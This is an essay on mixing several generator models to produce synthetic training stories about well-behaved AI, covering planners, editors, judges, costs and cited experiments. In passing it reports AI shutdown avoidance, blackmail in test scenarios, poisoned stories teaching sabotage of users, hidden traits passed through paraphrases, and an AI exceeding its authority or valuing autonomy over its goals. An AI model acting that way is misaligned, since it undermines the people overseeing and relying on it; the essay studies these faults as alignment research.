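- With r = 0.9, they count as about 1.05.

Suppose an outside model was trained on Claude's answers and shows one of Claude's habits half as often. An equal mix of stories from the two models would show the habit at 75% of Claude's rate, compared with 50% if the outside model lacked it.

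Distillation through text copies a model's behaviour but not its weights. An outside model distilled from Claude would therefore still avoid most of Claude's model-specific signal, but it would do much less to dilute Claude's attitudes.

### When every generator has the same fault

If all the generators write stories in which AIs accept a verified shutdown order, a developer can mix their stories for variety without weakening that lesson. But mixing doesn't weaken shared faults either. If most generators write AIs that invent reasons against their own replacement, the mixed corpus will teach that too.

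Suppose a developer wants AI characters to apologize for real mistakes but not for things that aren't their fault. In stories by good human writers, 10% contain a needless apology. Four generators include one in 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% of their stories. (All these figures are invented.)

In an equal mixture, 80% of stories would contain needless apologies, which is slightly better than using the worst generator alone and slightly worse than using the best. No choice of shares could bring the rate below 70%. Under the averaging model, biases are as likely to be positive as negative, but here all four are in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

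The mixture could also mislead a reviewer, who may see constant apologies from four companies' models and conclude that this is how a polite AI behaves. The developer might also compare the four stories written from each brief and discard any that differ from the majority. If the generators' apologies are independent of one another, this filter would raise the share of stories with needless apologies from 80% to about 89%, because it would mostly remove stories without them.

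Asking another model to judge the stories may not help. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Those judges were grading factual answers, but a judge that apologizes too much could well overlook the same habit in a story.

Mixing generators might even teach a shared fault more thoroughly. A student trained on one generator could associate the apologies with that generator's style and apologize less in other contexts. If the apologies appear in four styles, the student may be more likely to learn them as something all AIs do. This is a guess based on the experiments with insecure code and poisoned recipes, in which harmful behaviour stayed tied to particular cues.

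### Remedies for a shared fault

The easiest remedy is to put explicit instructions in the brief. A developer could specify that the AI apologizes once for a real mistake and then fixes it. If this cut needless apologies to 20% in every generator, it would help far more than any choice of how to divide the stories among generators.

Generators may not follow such an instruction equally well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that telling models to comply with shutdown requests reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Huang and colleagues found that models were better at choosing an action that fitted a value than at acting as a person who held it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by an average of 3.9% when it had to act as the person. It may therefore help to describe what the character does as well as what it values.

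An instruction can also replace one habit with another. When a model was told not to use its usual names, it repeated new ones, and banning apologies might produce constant thanks or reassurance. Developers can only write instructions against faults they have noticed.

Human writers don't share the models' post-training, so their stories can reveal faults that comparing models would miss. But diluting a fault takes many human stories. In the apology example, people would have to write 57% of the corpus, or nearly 6,900 of 12,000 stories, to cut the rate from 80% to 40%. People also have bad habits when they write about AI. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that science fiction had helped teach Claude to expect blackmail. A cheaper approach is to commission a few human stories, compare them with the models' stories, and include the best in the brief as examples.

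Base models are a reasonable choice if post-training causes the fault, and a base model wrote Anthropic's first set of stories. But base models were trained on the same science fiction, and recent ones were probably also trained on a lot of chatbot text, so they may still portray AI as apologetic. They are also harder to direct with a detailed brief.

Goel and colleagues found that older models' mistakes are less alike, but they measured this on exam questions, where weaker models also make more mistakes. The possibility of more varied values doesn't justify accepting worse stories.

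The developer should therefore look for shared faults first, then write instructions against them and check that each generator follows them. The human stories from the pilot can serve as the comparison. If two people had each written one story for each of 50 briefs, their 10% rate of needless apologies would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The generators' 80% rate would be clearly higher, even though the four generators would look normal if compared only with one another.

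## Where in the pipeline to mix

A corpus drafted by several models can still reflect one model's choices throughout. Someone has to write a brief before a generator drafts a story, and another model may then revise the draft or decide whether to keep it. Each of these steps can affect the corpus, so a developer needs to decide separately how many models should write briefs, draft, revise and select.

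### Six generators, one planner

The corpus that Tice and colleagues built, for example, contains 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens, written by six generators: two OLMo models, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, ServiceNow's Apriel, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. About half of the documents show an AI behaving well. The rest show one behaving badly, and the team used them to train a separate model for comparison. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind the corpus, says frontier labs now use its work on this kind of training.

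Tice and colleagues don't report how much of the text came from each generator, and none of their experiments compares one generator with another or with the mixture. Their results show that documents from six generators can work, but they don't show that using six works better than using one.

The missing comparison would be fairly cheap. Training each model from scratch cost about $35,000. The team also tried adding the documents at the end, by training a finished base model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. At the same cost per token, that would cost about $60. Training six students on documents from one generator each, and a seventh on documents from all six, would cost less than $500 before post-training.

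All six generators worked from scenarios written by a seventh model, Claude Opus 4.5. The team gave Claude 136 texts about AI safety, 53 of them from Anthropic's blog, and Claude turned them into 2,671 questions. Each question described a situation, a good action and a bad action, and Claude also listed the question's topics. The generators received the question, its topics and a type of document to write, such as a news article or a film synopsis, and had to explain why the AI took one action and not the other. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which the AI took the good action and about as many in which it took the bad one.

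A doubtful judgement by Claude could therefore affect thousands of documents. In one question, an AI has information that would help another AI solve a safety-critical problem, but it could share it only through a channel it isn't authorized to use. Claude labelled sharing as the good action, and GPT-5.2 chose the other option. If this question was among the 2,671, the generators wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI is right to exceed its authority. GPT-5.2 disagreed with Claude on fewer than 1% of questions, but 1% would be about 27 questions and 75,000 documents. Mixing generators doesn't balance such cases, because every generator had to write the action it was given.

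The generators also repeated wording from the shared prompt. The prompt included an instruction to focus on the AI's "preferences and propensities", and that phrase appears in a mock research paper, a news article, a lecture and a textbook chapter among the published samples.

The generators still added some content that wasn't in the brief. In the sample lecture, an AI turns down a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly because it prefers to keep autonomy over its goals, a motive few developers would want a student to learn. The refusal came from the brief, but the generator probably added the motive.

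### What the results do and don't cover

The rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions that the documents covered. It also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 textbook questions for which the team generated no documents, so the student had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

However, Claude also wrote the textbook questions. In many of the published examples, the bad option ends with an excuse starting with "since", and the good one ends with a concession starting with "even though". The generators had instructions not to repeat the options word for word, but a student might still have picked up Claude's way of framing a dilemma. Questions by another author would be a stricter test.

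Much of the effect survived post-training. With a system prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

In the same project, Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets improved behaviour much less than the documents did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents were closer to the test questions, and that most of the tokens in long stories go to plot and scenery. The stories also came from a different source, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the author.

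For a developer of training stories, this is a reason to keep them short and put the AI's decision at the centre.

### Dividing the briefs among generators

The simplest way to use several generators is to give each brief to one of them at random. Every story then has its own scenario, which is very valuable because Chen and colleagues found that varying the prompts could increase variety more than adding generators.

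The drawback of random assignment is that some generators may get no briefs about a rare situation. Suppose only ten briefs are about an AI that finds a flaw in its own monitoring. With four generators, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets none of the ten. A developer can avoid this by sorting the briefs by situation and dividing each group evenly among the generators.

Alternatively, every generator can write from every brief. This makes the student less likely to associate good conduct with one style, and it lets the developer compare the generators directly. But with four generators, a corpus of 40,000 stories would have only 10,000 scenarios, and any mistake in a brief would appear four times.

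Sorting the briefs seems better for most of the corpus. It ensures that the student trains on several generators' stories about each kind of situation, without repeating any scenario. The developer can still give a small set of briefs to every generator to compare their stories.

Developers choosing which generators to combine shouldn't rely on how well each one does alone. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026) tested mixtures of generators for training speech recognition, always with 500 synthetic conversations in total. The best pair was a GPT model and Claude Haiku, and adding more generators didn't help. When each was used alone, Gemini did much better than Qwen, yet two of the five best combinations included Qwen and none included Gemini. Speech recognition is a very different goal from good conduct, but the result is a reason to test combinations as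 well as individual models.

### Separating planning from drafting

One model can also plan the stories while another drafts them. This suits a developer whose own model understands the specification best but has stylistic habits the developer doesn't want to pass on. Anthropic did something similar for its first set of stories: Claude supplied the titles and a base model wrote the stories.

This design should also block most of the planner's model-specific signal, because the student never trains on the briefs. But the planner's judgement still shapes the stories, because the briefs set the situations, the tempting wrong choices and which actions count as good. If one model plans everything, the effective number of generators for those decisions is 1, however many models do the drafting.

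A developer can use planners from two families, or give one planner more varied material. Tice and colleagues found that basing the questions on source texts made the scenarios more diverse. But the choice of texts also introduces a slant. A planner given mostly one company's blog posts will probably write about the risks that company worries about.

Splitting the work among several models doesn't help if they are all closely related. FriendliAI's *Data provenance* lists the models used to create a set of training conversations based on a constitution. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the scenarios and drafted the prompts and responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 refined the prompts and rewrote the responses to fit the constitution. This probably saved money, but every creative step used a model from the same family.

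### A base model drafts and an assistant revises

Base models usually write more varied text than assistants, but they make more mistakes and are worse at following detailed instructions. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the strengths of both. A base model drafts a new item from three examples, then an assistant corrects the draft while keeping its central idea.

The base drafts were more varied than the assistant drafts on most tasks. Pairs of maths problems written by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an average embedding similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the assistant version. When asked to write posts for 20 online newsgroups, the base model covered 19 of them and the assistant covered 14. Revision hardly changed the similarity scores, so the drafts kept most of this variety.

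The team then trained a small Llama model on 1,000 problems from each source and tested it on school maths.

| Who drafted | Who revised | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| No training on generated problems | – | 21.8% |
| Llama assistant | Nobody | 17.8% |
| Llama base model | Nobody | 22.4% |
| Llama assistant | Llama assistant | 25.4% |
| Llama base model | Llama assistant | 29.8% |
| Llama assistant | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
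| Llama base model | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

Drafting with the base model raised the score by about 5 points in each comparison. Having the Llama assistant revise the drafts raised it by more than 7 points, so correcting mistakes mattered at least as much as the variety of the drafts.

That makes the method less promising for stories. A reviser can correct a wrong answer to a maths problem, but a story about an AI usually needs subtler changes to tone or motive. Embedding similarity mostly reflects subject matter, so a reviser could give every story the same moral tone without changing the score much. Zhu and colleagues tested maths, code, question answering, emails and newsgroup posts, but not fiction.

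A base model can also copy from its examples. On one coding task, it kept repeating phrases from them, which made its drafts more alike than the assistant's (0.47 against 0.39). A developer who tries this with stories should change the examples often.

Asking an assistant for several pieces in one response may also be an easier way to get variety. GPT-4o's emails had an average similarity of 0.57 when it wrote them one at a time and 0.36 when it wrote several in a single response, almost as low as the base model's 0.35. For stories, a developer could ask for five short outlines at once and then have the generator expand each one separately.

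### One editor or judge can undo the mixing

If one model rewrites every story, its wording ends up in all of them. The stories also keep traces of the models that drafted them, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually identify which model had written an answer, even after the answer was paraphrased. The student model may therefore learn from both the drafter and the editor.

The choice of editor matters most when the editor shares a base model with the student. If a developer uses outside generators to avoid its own model's hidden signals, but has its own assistant polish the results, the assistant chooses the final words and could reintroduce those signals. Each generator could instead revise its own drafts to bring them closer to the specification.

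A judge can change the style of a dataset just by selecting which stories to keep. Suppose four generators each write a story from every brief, and half of each generator's stories end with the AI explaining the moral. If the judge always ranks stories with such endings higher and keeps the top one of the four, about 94% of the selected stories will have one, because all four drafts lack one only 6% of the time. If the judge instead rejects the worst 10% of all stories, the share can rise to at most 56%.

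Using a judge to pick the best stories can also skew each generator's share. If the judge chooses its own family's story 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the effective number of generators falls from 4 to 1.9. Using a judge to remove bad stories is safer. Even if it rejects 40% of one generator's stories and 10% of the others', the effective number only falls to 3.9.

Early research showed that selecting which answers to train on can have a powerful effect. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) collected several answers to each prompt and trained student models on the one that scored best on a measure such as variety of vocabulary or lack of toxicity. The answers came either from one Llama 2 model or from five different models. For comparison, they trained other students on answers picked at random from the same pools.

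| Measure in the student | Source of answers | Llama student, random | Llama student, selected | Mixtral student, random | Mixtral student, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary (higher is better) | One model | 63.1 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| | Five models | 53.8 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | One model | 68.1 | 50.7 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| | Five models | 70.5 | 42.7 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

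Selection changed the students whether the answers came from one model or five. Selecting from five models gave the lowest toxicity scores, especially for the Llama student. But students trained on answers from the single Llama model had a more varied vocabulary, even when those answers were picked at random. This may be because some of the other models used a narrower vocabulary.

If a developer can measure what it wants, such as fewer needless apologies, it can produce many drafts with one generator and keep the best ones by that measure. Using several generators helps more with habits that nobody has thought to measure.

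Shimabucoro and colleagues also found that training can change which answers a model prefers when it is used as a judge. After training on Llama's answers, Mixtral preferred answers by Llama models 44% of the time, up from 39%. A developer who produces stories in several rounds should therefore avoid using a student from one round as the only judge in the next.

Mixing the output of whole pipelines is one way to avoid relying on a single model's preferences. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* to train detectors that spot faulty chatbot answers. Each of six models wrote faulty answers and selected the most convincing of its own. The team then compared detectors trained on one model's data with detectors trained on mixtures of the same size. The table gives their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy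 that runs from 0 to 1.

| Tested on | One generator | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the generators used in training | 0.938 | 0.912 |
| Text from other generators | 0.846 | 0.878 |
| A different kind of task | 0.867 | 0.858 |

Mixing made the detectors slightly worse on familiar generators and better on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that they relied less on one model's style. Mixing didn't help with new tasks. If stories work similarly, more generators will make the student less dependent on particular styles, but only more varied briefs will prepare it for new situations.

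### Terms of use

Contracts may limit the choice of generators more than price does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted customers' use of model output to develop competing models, and a company that trains a general-purpose assistant could well count as a competitor. Cohere's terms in 2024 barred customers from training other models on its output. Shimabucoro and colleagues needed special permission to use a Cohere model, even though several of them worked at Cohere.

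Companies revise these terms and can set different ones for different products, so a developer should check the current version for each model before generating stories. Depending on the wording, the restrictions can also apply to models used as planners, editors or judges. When the terms are unclear, written permission is the safest option.

Open models with permissive licences avoid much of this difficulty. NVIDIA uses such models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to write worked solutions in maths, code and science for its training data. Licences still vary between open models. A developer restricted to open models should also check which other models they were derived from.

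A developer that records which model and version wrote each brief, draft and revision can remove one generator's stories without discarding the whole corpus. This helps if the generator turns out to have a bad habit or its provider objects. Such records are easy to get wrong afterwards. Tice and colleagues name GPT-5 Mini as a generator in their main text but GPT-5 Nano in the caption to their prompt.

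### A plan for 100 million tokens

At 2,500 tokens each, the average length of Anthropic's later stories, a corpus of 100 million tokens holds 40,000 stories. A developer who has already chosen four generators through a pilot could produce it as follows:

1. People list about 200 situations and decide what good conduct is in each. This is the best place to spend human time, because each decision shapes about 200 stories.
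2. Two planners from different families write 37,000 briefs of about 300 tokens, with half of the briefs for each situation coming from each planner.
3. The developer divides 36,000 briefs equally among the four generators, within each situation and each planner's half. The other 1,000 go to all four generators, which brings the total to 40,000 stories.
4. Two judges from families that did none of the drafting check each story against its brief and the specification. They reject stories that break either one and don't rank the rest.
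5. The generator that wrote a rejected story tries again from the same brief, so that rejections don't change the shares.
6. People read about 400 of the accepted stories, along with some of those on which the judges disagreed. At eight minutes a story, the 400 would take about 53 hours.

The table shows the token budget if the judges reject one draft in five, planners write 20 briefs at a time from a 5,000-token source text, and each verdict takes 100 tokens.

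| Step | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs | 11 million | 9 million |
| Drafts | 125 million | 15 million |
| Verdicts | 10 million | 280 million |
| Total | 146 million | 304 million |

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly 1 billion tokens from small OpenAI and Google models, using the companies' discounts for large batches. At that rate, 146 million tokens would cost about $73. Stronger models cost much more. If writing cost 50 times as much, or $25 per million tokens, and reading cost $5 per million, the total would be about $5,200. (These higher prices are only illustrative, because rates differ between models and change often.)

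Long prompts can double that bill. Including a 20,000-token specification with each of the 50,000 drafts would add a billion input tokens, or another $5,000 at the same price. Discounts for repeated text would reduce this cost, as would including only the parts of the specification that apply to the situation.

Using four generators instead of one adds little to token costs. Most of the extra expense is staff time, since someone has to adapt the prompts to each generator, check its terms and read its stories for problems.

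The finished stories should go into training alongside ordinary text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixing synthetic text with web text worked better than synthetic text alone for every prompt it tested. When Tice and colleagues added their documents at the end of training, they used equal amounts of synthetic and earlier training text. At that ratio, the developer would add another 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

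Adding the stories late also makes a small corpus more practical. After post-training and with no system prompt, Tice and colleagues' model trained with 500 million synthetic tokens at the end chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained with 5.5 billion spread throughout. Nobody has shown that 100 million tokens of stories would do as well, but a corpus that size would be more than three times the size of Anthropic's set of 12,000 stories. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that late training may also pass on more hidden traits, so the models that draft the stories shouldn't share the student's base model.

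## What mixing costs in consistency

Using several generators can make a corpus less consistent in three ways. The stories may show conflicting versions of what a good AI does. A weaker generator, added for variety, may write worse stories. A mixture of styles may be harder for the student to learn from. The conflict over conduct is the most serious problem because the developer wants the stories to teach good conduct.

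### One brief, four endings

Suppose a brief describes an AI that keeps safety records for a factory. It discovers that its operator, the manager who gives it instructions, is falsifying them, and the brief says only that the AI behaves well. Four generators might end the story in four ways:

- The AI refuses to do any more work on the records.
- It reports the manager to the company's compliance office.
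- It reports the company to a government regulator.
- It does as the manager asks but attaches a note saying which figures are false.

In all four endings, the AI doesn't pretend the figures are true, and a student could learn that. This is a good lesson, but it leaves open the hard questions of whether an AI may help with the falsification or go outside the company.

The student could also learn to treat all four responses as acceptable. If it chose among them in the same proportions as the training data, it would report its operator to the government in a quarter of such cases and go along with the fraud in another quarter. Or it could associate each ending with the style of the generator that wrote it, much as GPT-4o associated harmful answers with the format of insecure code. Its behavior would then depend on the wording of the prompt.

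Stories with the wrong ending probably make a model's behavior worse, as well as diluting the stories with the right one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a baseline model with one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. On questions with a good and a bad option, the model trained on the good documents chose better than the baseline, and the model trained on the bad documents chose worse. OpenAI trained separate models on the two kinds of document, so the test doesn't show how they would interact in one corpus.

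### When different endings help

Different endings can teach a principle better than one repeated ending if the facts of each story explain the difference. For example, an AI refuses when its manager tells it to enter false figures. When it finds figures that someone else has falsified, it tells the compliance office, and when the compliance officer is the culprit, it tells the board. The AI follows the same rule throughout, which is to take no part and tell someone inside the company who can correct the problem. A student trained only on examples of reporting to the compliance office might report there even when the compliance officer was responsible.

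There is some evidence that showing a model the right behaviour teaches it little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to misbehave, in situations very similar to their tests. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to think carefully and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts the AI still declined, but it reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

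One of the published examples is close to the factory story. In it, an AI could alter performance data that its managers will use to judge it unfairly. It recognizes that this would be falsification and decides to finish its urgent work, document the situation openly, object to the unfair measure and look for proper channels. A story can therefore include several responses, as long as they don't conflict.

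The reasons a student model has been taught can also change how it generalizes from identical examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama base model, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications called for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

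This suggests that checking only what the AI does would miss some inconsistencies. Four generators could all have the AI report the manager internally, but each could give it a different reason: loyalty to the company, concern for the workers, respect for the law or fear of being caught. A student model could behave the same way in every factory case whichever reason it learned, but that reason could still change how it behaves in other situations.

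Teaching the specification first may help a student interpret varied stories. Li, Wichers and colleagues also wrote a specification about self-preservation and trained Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents discussing it. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats that showed the right behaviour. In tests like Anthropic's email scenario, harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning without the documents, even on chats with written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

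Another experiment compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes misused them to justify harm. In one Qwen model, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Explanations helped the student, so a developer who wants several generators to agree should probably give them the reasons for each rule too. However, none of these experiments compared different generators or trained one student on conflicting specifications.

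### The rewriting ablation

The strongest evidence for checking text against a specification comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a process to see its effect. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude create chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. In one, a security engineer asks whether to let automated defences shut down more of a power grid without human approval. Claude drafted and revised the user's message, then answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better.

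With every step in place, 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Skipping the revision of the user's message raised it only to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, so most of the benefit disappeared.

The ablation used chat transcripts, not stories. Claude wrote all the drafts and also rewrote them, so the rewriting did not resolve differences between model families. It may have helped by improving the reasoning in each answer rather than by making the answers more alike. The result is a good reason to check every story against the specification, but it doesn't show that one editor should rewrite them all.

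Kutasov and colleagues add that newer models could probably combine the last two steps because their first answers would be good enough. If so, each generator in a mixture could follow the specification in its first draft, and the developer might not need a separate editor.

### The cost of a weaker generator

A developer looking for variety may add a generator that writes less well than the others. The closest evidence comes from *OpenThoughts*, in which Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training datasets of worked solutions in maths, code and science. They ranked sources of coding questions by quality and drew the same total number of questions from the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen. Student models did best with two sources, averaging 41.3 across eight tests, and worst with sixteen, averaging 36.4, so the extra variety did not make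 up for the lower quality.

The choice of generator also had a large effect on student scores. Students trained on coding solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B averaged 44.2, compared with 42.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 29.0 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. DeepSeek-R1 was a stronger model than QwQ-32B, so a model's own test scores did not predict how well students trained on its solutions would do.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model in the comparison but produced the weakest students. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found the opposite using questions from Guha and colleagues' dataset. The strongest model produced the best students, and QwQ-32B produced the worst. The developer should therefore train a small student on each candidate's stories before choosing a model, instead of relying on benchmark rankings.

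Solutions to maths problems are an imperfect guide to fiction because a story has no correct answer. A plain story in which the AI behaves well may teach more than a beautifully written one in which it acts for no clear reason. A generator is weak for this purpose if it ignores parts of the brief, loses track of what each character knows, or can't give the AI a believable reason for its choice.

### Whether mixed styles are harder to learn

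Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tested whether a consistent style makes training data more effective. They had a model rewrite human answers to coding questions, keeping the meaning but changing the wording, and also had it answer similar questions from scratch. The table shows results for two models. The second column measures how much vocabulary variety differed between answers, so a lower figure means a more consistent style.

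| Source of answers | Spread in vocabulary | Correctness of answers | Student's coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.2 | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting people's answers | 8.2 | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5, from scratch | 8.1 | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, rewriting people's answers | 7.5 | 2.68 | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, from scratch | 8.9 | 1.70 | 26.4% |

When GPT-3.5 rewrote the human answers, their correctness score did not change, but the student model's score rose by about 3 points. Llama 2 13B's answers were just as consistent but had many more mistakes, and students trained on them did no better than those trained on human answers. Consistency seems to help when quality is similar, but it doesn't make up for poor quality.

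The experiment compared many people with one model, so it doesn't show the effect of mixing several models. GPT-3.5's answers may also have been easier for the students to learn from for reasons other than consistency.

In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on solutions from several models, expecting the mix to help it generalize. The student scored higher when trained on solutions from the best single model, and the mixture made its next-token predictions less certain. The researchers suspect that the models' reasoning styles conflicted, but they give no figures and did not test this explanation. The mixed version of *TelecomGPT-R1* also did worse until it was trained with reinforcement learning.

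Other results suggest that the way a developer combines the models matters more than their number:

- *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) collected correct solutions from three models and kept one for each problem, using a score based on how predictable its steps were to the untrained student. The resulting mixture beat training on the best single model's solutions.
- *H-OPD* (2026) trained a student on the token probabilities of two very different models. Averaging the two at every token left the student worse than before. Assigning each whole answer to one model worked much better.
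- *Open-MOPD* (2026) measured how far three specialist models disagreed about each token a student wrote. The disagreements were mostly small, and the study concludes that they were unlikely to be the main cause of the student's problems.

A corpus in which one generator writes each whole story is most like the version of *H-OPD* that assigned whole answers. Having generators take turns within a story would be riskier, since the character could change its mind halfway through. Choosing the stories most predictable to the student also seems unwise, because it would favour the student's existing habits.

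Mixed styles probably matter less for stories than for chat or worked solutions. In chat training, the student learns to answer in the style of its examples. A base model trained on stories has already learned from millions of authors, and the developer can set the assistant's style later. The AI character's own speech should still be consistent even if the narrators differ, because whether it refuses a manager curtly or kindly is partly a matter of conduct.

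### What an editor adds

Having one model edit every story to fit a single specification can restore consistency, but the editor adds its own imprint. The instructions Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude for rewriting documents show how easily this can happen. They let Claude copy a good document unchanged, but they also asked it to consider style and phrasing, so that the text would read as if written by a model that had absorbed the constitution.

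*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) used 13 measures of style to track how much three models changed writers' style when revising 300 personal narratives. The table gives the average size of the changes in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Editor | Told to improve the story | Told to rewrite it | Told to improve it but keep the author's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
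| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

When told to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 measures in the same direction. They used longer words, more commas and fewer contractions, and they used "I" less often. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

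Some changes affected how the narrators explained themselves. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became less common, while abstract nouns and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. Causal words declined even when the prompt asked for the author's voice. An edit meant to improve a training story could therefore harm it by removing the character's explicit reasons. Model-written stories may change less, since they probably have many of these features already.

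Light edits can also change meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. A similar slip in the factory story could reverse the AI's reason for reporting the manager.

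Even a faithful edit can pass on hidden traits if the editor and student share a base model. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. They then trained another copy of the model on only the close paraphrases. That copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

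The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and Gisler and colleagues did not try a student from another family. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with paraphrases by a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference for tigers. An editor unrelated to the student should avoid most of this effect.

Ordinary editing also leaves the traces of the original generator that Sun and colleagues detected. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites summaries to make classifiers attribute them to another model. It succeeded 68.3% of the time when imitating commercial models. Targeted rewriting can therefore hide the original generator, but the result carries the style of the imitated model.

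### Rotating the editors

A developer could assign stories at random to several editors, so that no editor's habits appear throughout the corpus. This helps when the editors have different habits. In van Nuenen's tests, Claude split sentences and added about nine per story, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged them and removed four or five.

Rotating editors doesn't reduce the changes that all of them make. If the three models each improved a third of the stories, the average change would be about 1.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4 alone. Using only the editor that changes the stories least would protect the original voices better than rotating. The editors may also interpret the specification differently, which would bring back the problem that editing was supposed to solve.

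People could edit the stories instead, but this is expensive and may not remove the generators' style either. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked people to edit model-written text to sound like their own writing. The edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the people's unaided writing. Human editors are probably more useful for correcting a character's conduct than for restoring variety.

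### Rejecting stories instead of rewriting them

A judge that only accepts or rejects stories adds no words to them, and it can require generating less text than an editor does. Suppose four generators follow the required conduct in 95%, 90%, 80% and 40% of their drafts. To get an equal number of accepted stories from each, the developer would need an average of about 1.5 drafts per accepted story. An editor that rewrites every story would need one draft and one rewrite for each, or about twice the text of the finished corpus.

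The judge will miss some bad stories. If 20% of drafts break the specification and the judge catches 90% of those, about 2.4% of the accepted stories will still be bad, or about 290 in a corpus of 12,000. In *Story Imprinting*, a smaller share (100 stories in 6,000) taught a student model to sabotage users who insulted it. The bad stories would matter most if they all involved one rare situation, so the developer should check each kind of brief separately.

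Rejecting drafts also can't add what the remaining ones lack. When Kutasov and colleagues used a judge to remove transcripts in which the AI misbehaved, training on the rest was still much less effective than training on transcripts with better reasoning. Guha and colleagues likewise found that none of their methods for filtering answers clearly beat keeping all of them. If most drafts show the right action without a convincing reason, the developer needs to change the brief.

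### Fixing the conduct and leaving the voice free

The brief is the best place to restore consistency, because it can specify what the AI does without supplying the prose. For the factory story, the brief could specify that the AI refuses to enter false figures, tells the manager why, and reports the matter to the compliance office but not to anyone outside the company. It should also include the reasons, for example that workers' safety depends on the records and that people with the proper authority should decide what happens next. The narrator, setting, period, names and plot can remain open.

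If the specification allows an outside report when every internal channel has failed, that case should have its own brief, which states that those channels have failed. The generators' endings will then differ only where the developer wants them to.

Someone should check the briefs before the generators start writing. The Alignment Forum post *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a pipeline in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes scenarios from a list of desired traits. A critique step then checks that each scenario is realistic and would bring out the intended trait. It also considers how a model would answer without special instructions, which helps catch scenarios that produce only platitudes. Checking at this stage keeps the critic's prose out of the finished stories.

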